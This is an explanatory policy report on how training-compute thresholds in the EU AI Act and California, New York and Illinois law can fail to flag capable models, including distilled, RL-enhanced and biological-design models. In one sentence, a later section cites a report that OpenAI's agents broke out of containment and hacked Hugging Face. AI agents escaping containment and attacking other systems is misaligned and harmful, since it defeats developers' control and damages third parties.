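# Kinds of AI model that training-compute thresholds cannot flag

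## How a training-compute threshold screens AI models

A training-compute threshold is a legal rule that singles out AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers of models above the threshold have extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, includes such a threshold. California passed a similar law in 2025, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

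Legislators worry about what a model can do and how much harm could follow, but both are hard to measure, especially before the model exists. They use training compute as a stand-in because it is easier to count. But a regulator could count every operation correctly and still miss some models that become highly capable, or dangerous in one narrow field, without much training of their own. A small model can learn from the answers of a large one. A little extra training can sharply improve an existing model, and so can letting it work longer on each question. Specialised models for designing proteins or genomes can need far less training than a general chatbot.

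### Training, use and the unit of account

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure called an architecture. Training runs data through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. A language model trains on text split into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and its basic task is to predict the next token.

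Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining is the long run on a huge and varied body of data that gives the model its general abilities. Post-training is all later training. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from selected examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Inference is the use of the model to produce answers, without changing its parameters.

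Training and inference overlap more than these definitions suggest. During reinforcement learning, the model has to produce answers before they can be scored. A developer can also run inference on one model to generate training text for another. Lawmakers who want to count training compute have to decide whether to include such inference, and not all of them have made the same choice.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A chip's speed, by contrast, is the number of operations it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, which performs 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at full speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, a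 single A100 would need roughly a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is why developers use many thousands of chips at once.

### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers estimate training compute rather than counting each operation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two methods, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware.

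The design-based formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The 6 comes from the work done for each parameter on each token. Computing a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text:

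6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

D counts a token each time it is used in training. Another of the Commission's models went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. Because the formula multiplies size by data, a small model can have a larger total than a bigger one. A model with 600 million parameters, less than a sixth the size of the 3.8-billion-parameter one, comes out at 1.3 × 10²³ because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, P must be the number in use, or the estimate will be too high.

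The hardware-based formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed in operations per second, and U their utilisation, the share of that peak they reach in practice. The Commission applies it to an image-generating model that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. That is 7.2 × 10⁸ chip-seconds. With a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and a utilisation of 50%, the total is about 10²³ FLOP. This method needs no knowledge of the model's design, only of the machines and how hard they worked.

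Providers may use either method, or another, as long as they judge the result to be accurate to within 30%, to the best of their knowledge. This margin is generous for a rule with a strict cutoff. A provider could report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, when the true total was 1.17 × 10²⁵, just over it, and the estimate would still be acceptable. Operations on low-precision numbers count the same as operations on high-precision ones.

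### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, make the most developed case for using training compute to screen models. Their argument starts from scaling laws, which researchers have found across many models. As training compute rises, a model's loss, a numerical measure of its prediction errors, falls fairly predictably. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks. More capable models can do more damage if they are misused or pursue the wrong goals. People also rely on them more, so their failures do more harm.

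So compute tracks loss, loss tracks capability and capability tracks risk, but all three links are loose. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least for a while, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss declines smoothly. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, including how many people want to misuse it and how well society can absorb an attack. Heim and Koessler accept all this and call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They also acknowledge that pretraining might come to matter less for a model's final abilities, though in 2024 they expected any such shift to be gradual.

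Supporters' argument for using training compute despite its limits is mostly practical. Large training runs take careful planning and a great deal of money, so before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use. The model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. Outsiders can also check compute use. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute its customer used without seeing the training data or the model's design.

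Training compute is also hard to game. A developer might arrange for a model to score badly on a benchmark without making it less able, but a developer who cuts training compute gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler state that cutting compute has this effect only for a given architecture and training method. This limit is important because a developer who changes the method, for instance by training on a stronger model's answers, may use less compute and keep the ability.

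A threshold of around 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations exempts universities and most start-ups, because training runs that large are too expensive for them. Using 2024 rental prices and an optimistic assumption, Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips cost about $7 million for a 10²⁵-operation run and about $70 million for a 10²⁶-operation run. These figures exclude staff and everything beyond the pretraining run. As chips get cheaper, the same threshold covers smaller firms.

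Other metrics would track risk more closely than training compute does. Heim and Koessler discuss tests of a model's capabilities, direct estimates of its risk, and the number of people who use it. They reject these metrics for the initial screening because the metrics are hard to measure or available too late, and propose adding them afterwards.

### A screen in two steps

Heim and Koessler recommend using training compute as an "initial filter" to pick out the models that deserve attention. Developers, regulators or outside evaluators then do the more expensive work of examining what a flagged model can do and deciding which precautions it needs. Doctors screen for disease in the same way, with a cheap test for everyone and a biopsy or scan for those who test positive. Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide what needs closer examination. The US Environmental Protection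 Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether contaminants exceed a set concentration, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they pose.

The steps follow this order because a crude measure should trigger only demands that are easy to meet and reverse. Exceeding the threshold can justify notification, testing and some temporary precautions, but it cannot show that a model is dangerous. Heim and Koessler argue that it should not determine which safeguards the developer must keep.

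As in medical screening, the sensitivity of this first step is the share of models deserving close scrutiny that it flags. A false negative is a model that deserves scrutiny but isn't flagged. If 20 models on the market deserved close scrutiny and the threshold flagged 15, its sensitivity would be 75% and there would be five false negatives.

A closer look can clear a model that the threshold flagged wrongly, and EU law has a procedure for this. A provider whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, using actual or forecast benchmark results, design details and any other evidence of its abilities. The provider must prove its case and keep meeting its duties while the European Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they address. A model below the threshold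 is not flagged, so it gets no closer look unless another rule brings it in, such as the Commission's power to designate models itself.

### The thresholds as of December 2026

The first large government scheme of this type was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. It required American companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The companies had to describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10²⁶ threshold remains in state law.

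| Law | Threshold | Applies from | Who must assess the model's risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | every provider above the threshold |
| California, SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | more than 10²⁶ operations | 1 January 2027 | developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
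| Illinois, SB 315 | more than 10²⁶ operations | 1 January 2027 | developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |

The EU's AI Act has a category called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to belong in this category once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that the model will pass it. Since developers budget compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pretraining run starts, and to keep monitoring it if the estimate is below the threshold. Providers of models in the category must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents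 and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The presumption applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. This is a rule of thumb, and the facts about a particular model can override it. A chess program or weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not a general-purpose model, because it does only a narrow set of tasks.

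For the first year, the duties carried no penalties. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The American state laws share most of their wording, though New York's began differently. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original RAISE Act covered models that had both used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, as well as any model distilled from one of them. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that replaced the cost test and the distillation clause with California's definition. Illinois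 then adopted the same definition.

Under all three laws, a "frontier model" must be a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The laws count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

The duties that a flag triggers depend on the size of the company. In New York, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), every developer of a frontier model must publish a short transparency report, including the release date and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only a "large frontier developer", with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also write and follow a framework for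 assessing catastrophic risk and publish summaries of the results. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same revenue threshold in Illinois, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which the other two states do not. In these states, a small company flagged for a very large model would therefore only have to publish the transparency report and report incidents, whereas in the EU the flag would lead to an evaluation.

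The EU and state laws also screen for different things, so an unflagged model could count as a miss under one but not the other. The EU targets models as capable as the most advanced ones, a level the Commission expects to rise over time. The states target catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

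Federal agencies may challenge all three state laws. President Trump has ordered them to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT names the New York and California laws as prime targets.

### Which operations count

The EU's rule is the broadest. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, a passage in the preamble that guides how to read the articles, the total includes all computation used before deployment for activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding but set out how it will enforce the law, give a general rule that providers should include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

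Under the guidelines, if a developer uses a model to write training text and keeps that text private, the operations used to write it count, including those for text the developer threw away. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the operations for all 100, because finding the best 10 required making the rest. If the developer builds a model by merging the parameters of existing ones, the compute used to train those models counts too.

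Other compute stays out of the total:

- the generation of synthetic data that anyone can access
- evaluations and red-teaming, which diagnose the model without improving it
- exploratory research and failed experiments, where the only benefit is what people learned
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of the parent model in distillation
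- the repetition of calculations to save memory

Some of these exclusions are easy to defend. Counting the compute used for safety testing, for example, could discourage developers from doing it. The exclusion of reward models is harder to defend and fits poorly with the general rule, since a reward model is built to improve the main model. The Commission reserves the right to change the list as the technology changes.

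In the copy of California's SB 53 published by Counsel Stack, the quantity of computing power includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same sentence, as does the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Post-training therefore counts under both the EU and state texts, although the EU recital covers reinforcement learning only in general terms and the state texts name it.

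The EU's method counts compute used to generate private synthetic training data, while the states' definition does not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate private training text with a model. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ under the EU's method. Under the states' wording it is 9 × 10²⁵, which is below their threshold, unless a regulator or a court treats generating the text as part of the original training run.

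The state laws also tie the count to a particular developer. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. On a plain reading, a company that downloads another firm's frontier model and fine-tunes it with little compute would not become a frontier developer by releasing the result.

Heim and Koessler favored leaving post-training compute out of the count. They argued that scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, so there is no empirical basis for a threshold on the larger total. Fine-tuning also added little compute, usually around 1% of the pretraining amount and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. And developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, often at different companies, so recounting each time would be a great burden. But they accepted that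 post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If 1% more compute can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase, counting it makes the total more complete but not much better for identifying capable models.

### Whether the EU has moved its line

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, without new legislation, and has been under pressure to do so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold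 among the Commission's priorities for 2026. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the existing threshold within months.

An amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the AI Act in the summer of 2026. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes it as a response to implementation problems such as missing technical standards. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act, and added two prohibited practices. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it rolled back nothing already in force. The presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP had applied since August 2025, so it appears to stand, and there is no sign of a delegated act replacing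 it.

The Commission issued the guidelines on 18 July 2025, but a bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists guidelines on the scope of the general-purpose rules as published on 18 July 2026. The later date looks like an error, though it may refer to a revised edition, which could change the list of operations that count.

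## Structural misses told apart from outdated thresholds and evasion

A training-compute threshold can miss a model because lawmakers set it too high, because the developer reports the wrong figure, or because training compute is the wrong thing to measure for that model. Only the last is a structural miss, which neither a better threshold nor honest reporting would fix. The European Commission could therefore catch some unflagged models by lowering its threshold, but it would still miss others.

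A model is a structural miss under a law if it meets three conditions. It is as capable or dangerous as the models the law is meant to flag. It goes unflagged even though its developer has counted every operation correctly under the law's rules. Its capability or danger comes from something that the count leaves out or badly undervalues.

The last condition is the hardest to check. One way to check it is to compare the real model with a hypothetical plain model, pretrained from scratch in the same year with the best methods then available and the same number of counted operations. If the plain model would be about as capable as the real one, the count has worked and the threshold is too high. If it would be far weaker, the count leaves out whatever made the real model more capable.

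### Other ways to go unflagged

Thresholds go out of date because developers learn to get more from each operation. Policy analyst Dean Ball's 2024 newsletter essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional, gives the example of GPT-4, which by his figures had 1.8 trillion parameters at its launch in March 2023. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, separates this problem from the structural one, arguing that regulators could cope by updating the threshold periodically if more efficient pretraining were the only change.

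False or incomplete reports are a problem of enforcement. Ball worried about developers who split a training run among several data centers. Suppose a developer spreads 10²⁶ operations evenly over four sites, and the law requires each site to identify only those customers who use 10²⁶ or more. Each site runs only 2.5 × 10²⁵ for the developer, so none has to identify it. The developer must still count all 10²⁶ toward the model's legal total. An inspector with access to all four sites would find the missing operations, but inspection can't help when the law doesn't count the operations in the first place. Ball did not expect the leading American companies to hide compute this way, and he considered training across distant sites a serious technical challenge.

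A model can also go unflagged because its training compute falls just below the threshold, for example at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the EU's threshold is 10²⁵. Every cutoff produces such cases, and the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows adds more. These cases do limited damage, because a model trained the ordinary way with slightly less compute should be only slightly weaker than the weakest models above the threshold, whereas a structural miss can be as capable as the strongest of them.

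Some gaps in these laws have nothing to do with compute. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold determines which incidents developers must report, so the case is not evidence that the training-compute threshold missed a model.

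### The argument behind the screen

The case for leaving models below the threshold alone has three premises:

1. Risk follows capability: a less capable model can do less harm.
2. Capability follows compute: a model made with less compute is less capable.
3. The count is complete: the legal total includes the compute that made the model capable.

If all three claims hold, a model with a low compute total can do little harm. Supporters have defended the claims about risk and capability at length, but they tend to leave the claim about the count unstated, perhaps because it was nearly true when lawmakers chose their thresholds. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90–99% of all training compute when the AI Act was drafted.

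Distillation makes the count of training compute incomplete. Epoch AI identifies three uses of compute behind a distilled model: training the small "student", training the large "teacher", and generating the teacher outputs that the student learns from. Regulators typically count only the student's training, although the teacher's training largely determines what the student can learn.

Inference compute is missing from the count because it is used after training, often at a customer's expense. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, with higher limits on the compute they could use, leaving their training compute unchanged. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limits changed both the agents' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve.

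Reinforcement learning weakens the link between compute and capability. The EU and state laws count its operations the same way as pretraining operations, although their effects can be very different. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Epoch AI estimates that this training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably based on. The same amount of compute used for more pretraining would have barely changed GPT-4o's performance.

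For biological design tools, capability is a poor guide to risk, at least if capability means being good at many things. A tool that designs proteins may be dangerous even if it is useless for everything else. It can also be trained at a different scale, which is why the Biden order set a separate, lower threshold for biological models. Because the current laws cover only general-purpose or foundation models, a narrow biological tool could exceed 10²⁶ operations and still not be flagged.

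A single model can combine several of these problems. For example, a developer might distill a small model from a large one, improve it with reinforcement learning and then let it work on each question for an hour. Whether a model is a structural miss can also depend on the law. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, a small language model, accounted for about a quarter of its pretraining compute budget, by Epoch AI's figures. The EU's method counts the compute used to generate synthetic text if the developer keeps the text private, while the Biden order did not count it. A model that owed its abilities to private synthetic text could therefore be flagged under the EU's method but be a structural miss under the Biden order.

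### DeepSeek-V3 and the Claude models

DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is often cited as proof that compute thresholds don't work. It performed about as well as leading American models of the time on many benchmarks. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. By the design-based formula, its pretraining compute was

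6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. (Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, well above the EU's threshold, but most of those operations never took place.)

DeepSeek-V3 is a case of efficient pretraining, not a structural miss. The formula includes the operations that gave the model most of its abilities, and another developer using the same methods and the same compute could expect a similar result. However, DeepSeek also used outputs from its reasoning model R1 in post-training, so some of V3's reasoning ability came from distillation. If V3 should have been flagged, the main problem was that the threshold was about three times too high.

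The Claude models, made by the American company Anthropic, are a harder case. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a December 2026 statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and that many used far less. He added that people usually overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models.

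Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the reason in a post on the same day, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability in recent years, and Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute would remain perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies would still need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but the size of one run would indicate much less about the model.

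On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish's figure includes post-training, and called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let everyone publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier and a pause in AI development could not last as long.

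Vladimir Nesov, replying in backslashN's thread, pointed out that "most" allows exceptions. Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, used less. Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP but now considered a figure four times lower, 7.5 × 10²⁵, which is under the state threshold but more than seven times the EU's.

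Nesov was also less pessimistic about checking compute. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods discovered since then make each operation three times as effective, a developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, and more to match its successors. These numbers are guesses, but on this reading capability still rises with compute, and only the amount needed for a given capability has changed.

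How much of Anthropic's case is structural depends on what "progress in algorithms" covers. If it means better pretraining, the state threshold is just out of date. But Kaplan also observes that reinforcement learning can raise a model's capability while barely changing its pretraining loss, and Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from Mythos. A miss caused by either kind of gain would be structural. A training-compute total below 10²⁶ fits all of these explanations, so the disclosure shows that the state laws can miss frontier models but not why.

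If training Fable took more than 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic is a frontier developer under the state laws, regardless of how much compute its other models used. An Opus model trained below that threshold would not itself be a frontier model.

### What a lower threshold would catch

The EU could catch DeepSeek-V3 by lowering its threshold from 10²⁵ to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but this would create more false alarms, meaning flagged models that don't deserve close scrutiny. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the current threshold by the end of 2028. If 200 models exceeded it and 20 of them were close to the frontier, regulators would have 180 false alarms to clear even without lowering the threshold.

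According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. That would catch a Claude model of the size Nesov describes. The burden would be smaller in the American states than in the EU, because small companies in those states need not assess catastrophic risk. Even so, the number of flagged models would grow quickly. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) cites projections of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The first model above 10²⁶, xAI's Grok 3, appeared only in February 2025.

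Regulators therefore have reason to lower the threshold, because training is becoming more efficient, and reason to raise it, because cheaper chips bring more and smaller companies above it. Epoch AI concludes from its projections of model counts that regulators must either handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would exempt more of the efficient models.

The trade-off in lowering a threshold is much worse for structural misses. A threshold low enough to catch a student model trained with 10²³ FLOP would sit at the point where the Commission begins to treat models as general-purpose, so nearly every general-purpose model in Europe would count as a systemic risk until its provider proved otherwise. Lowering the threshold to catch models improved by reinforcement learning would also flag the wrong models. A model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining and another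 8 × 10²³ of reinforcement learning has a total of 8.8 × 10²⁴. A threshold of 8.5 × 10²⁴ would catch it, but would also catch every ordinary model that had slightly more pretraining and lacked the ability added by reinforcement learning.

No training-compute threshold can separate light use of a model from heavy use, because the training compute is the same, so the regulator has to flag the model for everyone or for no one. Lowering the general threshold would not cover biological tools that the law excludes by category. Lawmakers would have to write a separate rule for them, as the Biden order did.

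### Hooker's objection and the first-filter reply

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. Her employer, the AI company Cohere, presented the argument to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Cohere trains its own models, so it had a stake in the rules, but the argument should still be answered on its merits.

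One objection to compute thresholds is that compute is an unstable proxy for risk. Developers can raise capability by removing duplicate or poor training data, fine-tuning, giving a model tools or inventing a better architecture, often without using more compute. Risk also depends on things that compute does not measure, such as the contents of the training data and the setting in which people use the model. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with those in medicine and aviation, such as the threshold for low birth weight, which have a clear and well-evidenced relation to harm.

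Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Cohere points to small models that outperform large ones, such as Meta's Llama-3 8B, which beats Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. But Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so its training compute was about a fifth of Falcon's. Compute still ranks the two models in the wrong order, but by a much smaller margin than their parameter counts suggest. Cohere also objected that probably no existing model would meet the thresholds, but models have since met them.

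Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, because compute is meant only as an initial filter. They leave some dangerous low-compute models to other kinds of regulation.

The reply that the threshold is a first filter answers only the half of the objection that concerns false alarms. If Falcon 180B had used enough compute to trigger a flag, an evaluator could have cleared it. But a dangerous model whose training compute falls below the threshold never reaches the evaluator. If anything, calling the threshold a first filter raises the standard it has to meet, because a first filter can tolerate many false alarms but very few misses.

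Supporters can also point to Epoch AI, which expects new frontier capabilities to keep appearing first in the models with the most compute, even as smaller models catch up. If so, a regulator who examines the largest models would learn of a dangerous ability before it spread to models below the threshold. California's legislators seem to have reasoned similarly. In a finding in *California SB 53* (2025), they acknowledge that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

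This defense works best for distillation, because a capable teacher has to exist before the student does, and a regulator may already have tested the teacher. It is weaker if Kaplan is right that frontier models can be trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. It may fail altogether for a protein-design tool, because the tool's most dangerous ability need not have appeared first in a larger, flagged model.

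## Spectrum bias and the changing mix of models

The harm from structural misses depends on how common they are. If nearly every dangerous model gets its abilities from a large pretraining run, a compute threshold that overlooks the other kinds will still catch almost all dangerous models. As the other kinds become more common, the threshold will miss a larger share of them all, even if it works as well as before on each kind. In medicine, this problem is called spectrum bias, the error of assuming that a test's accuracy on one mix of patients will hold for a different mix.

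### One test with two sensitivities

Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 that a study can overrate a test if the sick and healthy people in it cover too narrow a range. Their examples included the blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that many bowel tumors release, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, which doctors hoped would reveal bacterial infections. Both tests looked promising at first and then disappointed, and Ransohoff and Feinstein thought that better-designed studies might have prevented this.

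*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the problem with a pregnancy test. Nearly everyone at an antenatal clinic is either definitely pregnant or, like a friend who has come along, very likely not. The wider community includes women in the very early stages of pregnancy, whom the test is more likely to miss. A study at the clinic would therefore make the test look better than it is in general use.

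*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) measured spectrum bias in 366 adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic whose clinicians suspected a urinary tract infection or wanted to rule one out. Before seeing any results, the clinicians recorded each patient's symptoms and estimated the chance of infection. Laboratory staff who did not know these estimates then tested the urine with a dipstick, which gives a quick answer, and a culture, which shows how many bacteria are present. The dipstick detected 92% of infections among the 107 patients whose estimated chance was above 50%, but only 56% among the other 259.

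The dipstick's overall sensitivity is an average of those two figures, weighted by each group's share of the infected patients. If half of the infected patients came from each group, the dipstick would catch 74% of infections. If 80% came from the low-probability group, it would catch 63%. A doctor cannot tell from the average alone how well the test works on a particular kind of patient, yet studies tend to report only averages over broad populations, according to *Spectrum bias*, an article written from a family doctor's perspective.

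Some researchers dislike the word "bias" here. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that Ransohoff and Feinstein never used the term "spectrum bias". Mulherin and Miller proposed "spectrum effect" in 2002 because tests naturally perform differently in different patients. Others keep both terms. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* describes a usage in which a spectrum effect is any difference in accuracy between groups of patients, and it leads to a bias when it also changes how likely a patient with a given result is to be ill.

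Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the practical consequences with an imaginary family doctor who is considering a new test for bacterial infection. About 10% of his patients with coughs and colds have one. A study of hospital patients found that the test had a sensitivity and a specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative) of 97% each. With those figures, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected. A study in the general population found a sensitivity of only 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lowers the chance to 50%. If the doctor relied on the hospital study and prescribed antibiotics to everyone who tested positive, he would expect to waste about a fifth of the prescriptions but would actually waste half.

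### The models that made compute look reliable

The term has spread beyond medicine. *Questioning causality on sex, gender and COVID-19, and identifying bias* (2021), which includes a catalog of biases in data analysis, applies it to facial recognition systems that are less accurate for Black people because white people are overrepresented. Nobody appears to have applied it to compute thresholds, so the comparison is untested.

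No study has measured how many dangerous models a compute threshold catches. Lawmakers based their confidence in thresholds on scaling laws, which researchers established on language models that owed most of their ability to pretraining. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes a chart of 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly go with lower loss. But pretraining works by reducing that loss, and the chart cannot show what a model gained from reinforcement learning. Judging compute by such a chart introduces spectrum bias, as does judging a pregnancy test by its results at an antenatal clinic, where nearly all the patients are already known to be pregnant.

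According to Erben and colleagues, training compute helps predict a model's average performance across many tasks, but does not reliably predict its performance on any one of them. This matters for a law about catastrophic risk because the danger may come from a single ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

Erben and colleagues conclude that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. One of them, Lennart Heim, argued in 2024 for using compute as an initial filter. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reaches the same conclusion about the correlation.

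The mix of models seems to have changed, at least at the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with growth speeding up in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the faster growth, and the index tracks the best models' capabilities, not how many models are dangerous.

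A comparison in Kaplan's post shows how a change in the mix of models can mislead a regulator. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than the company's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index while o3 scored 149. A limit on pretraining loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

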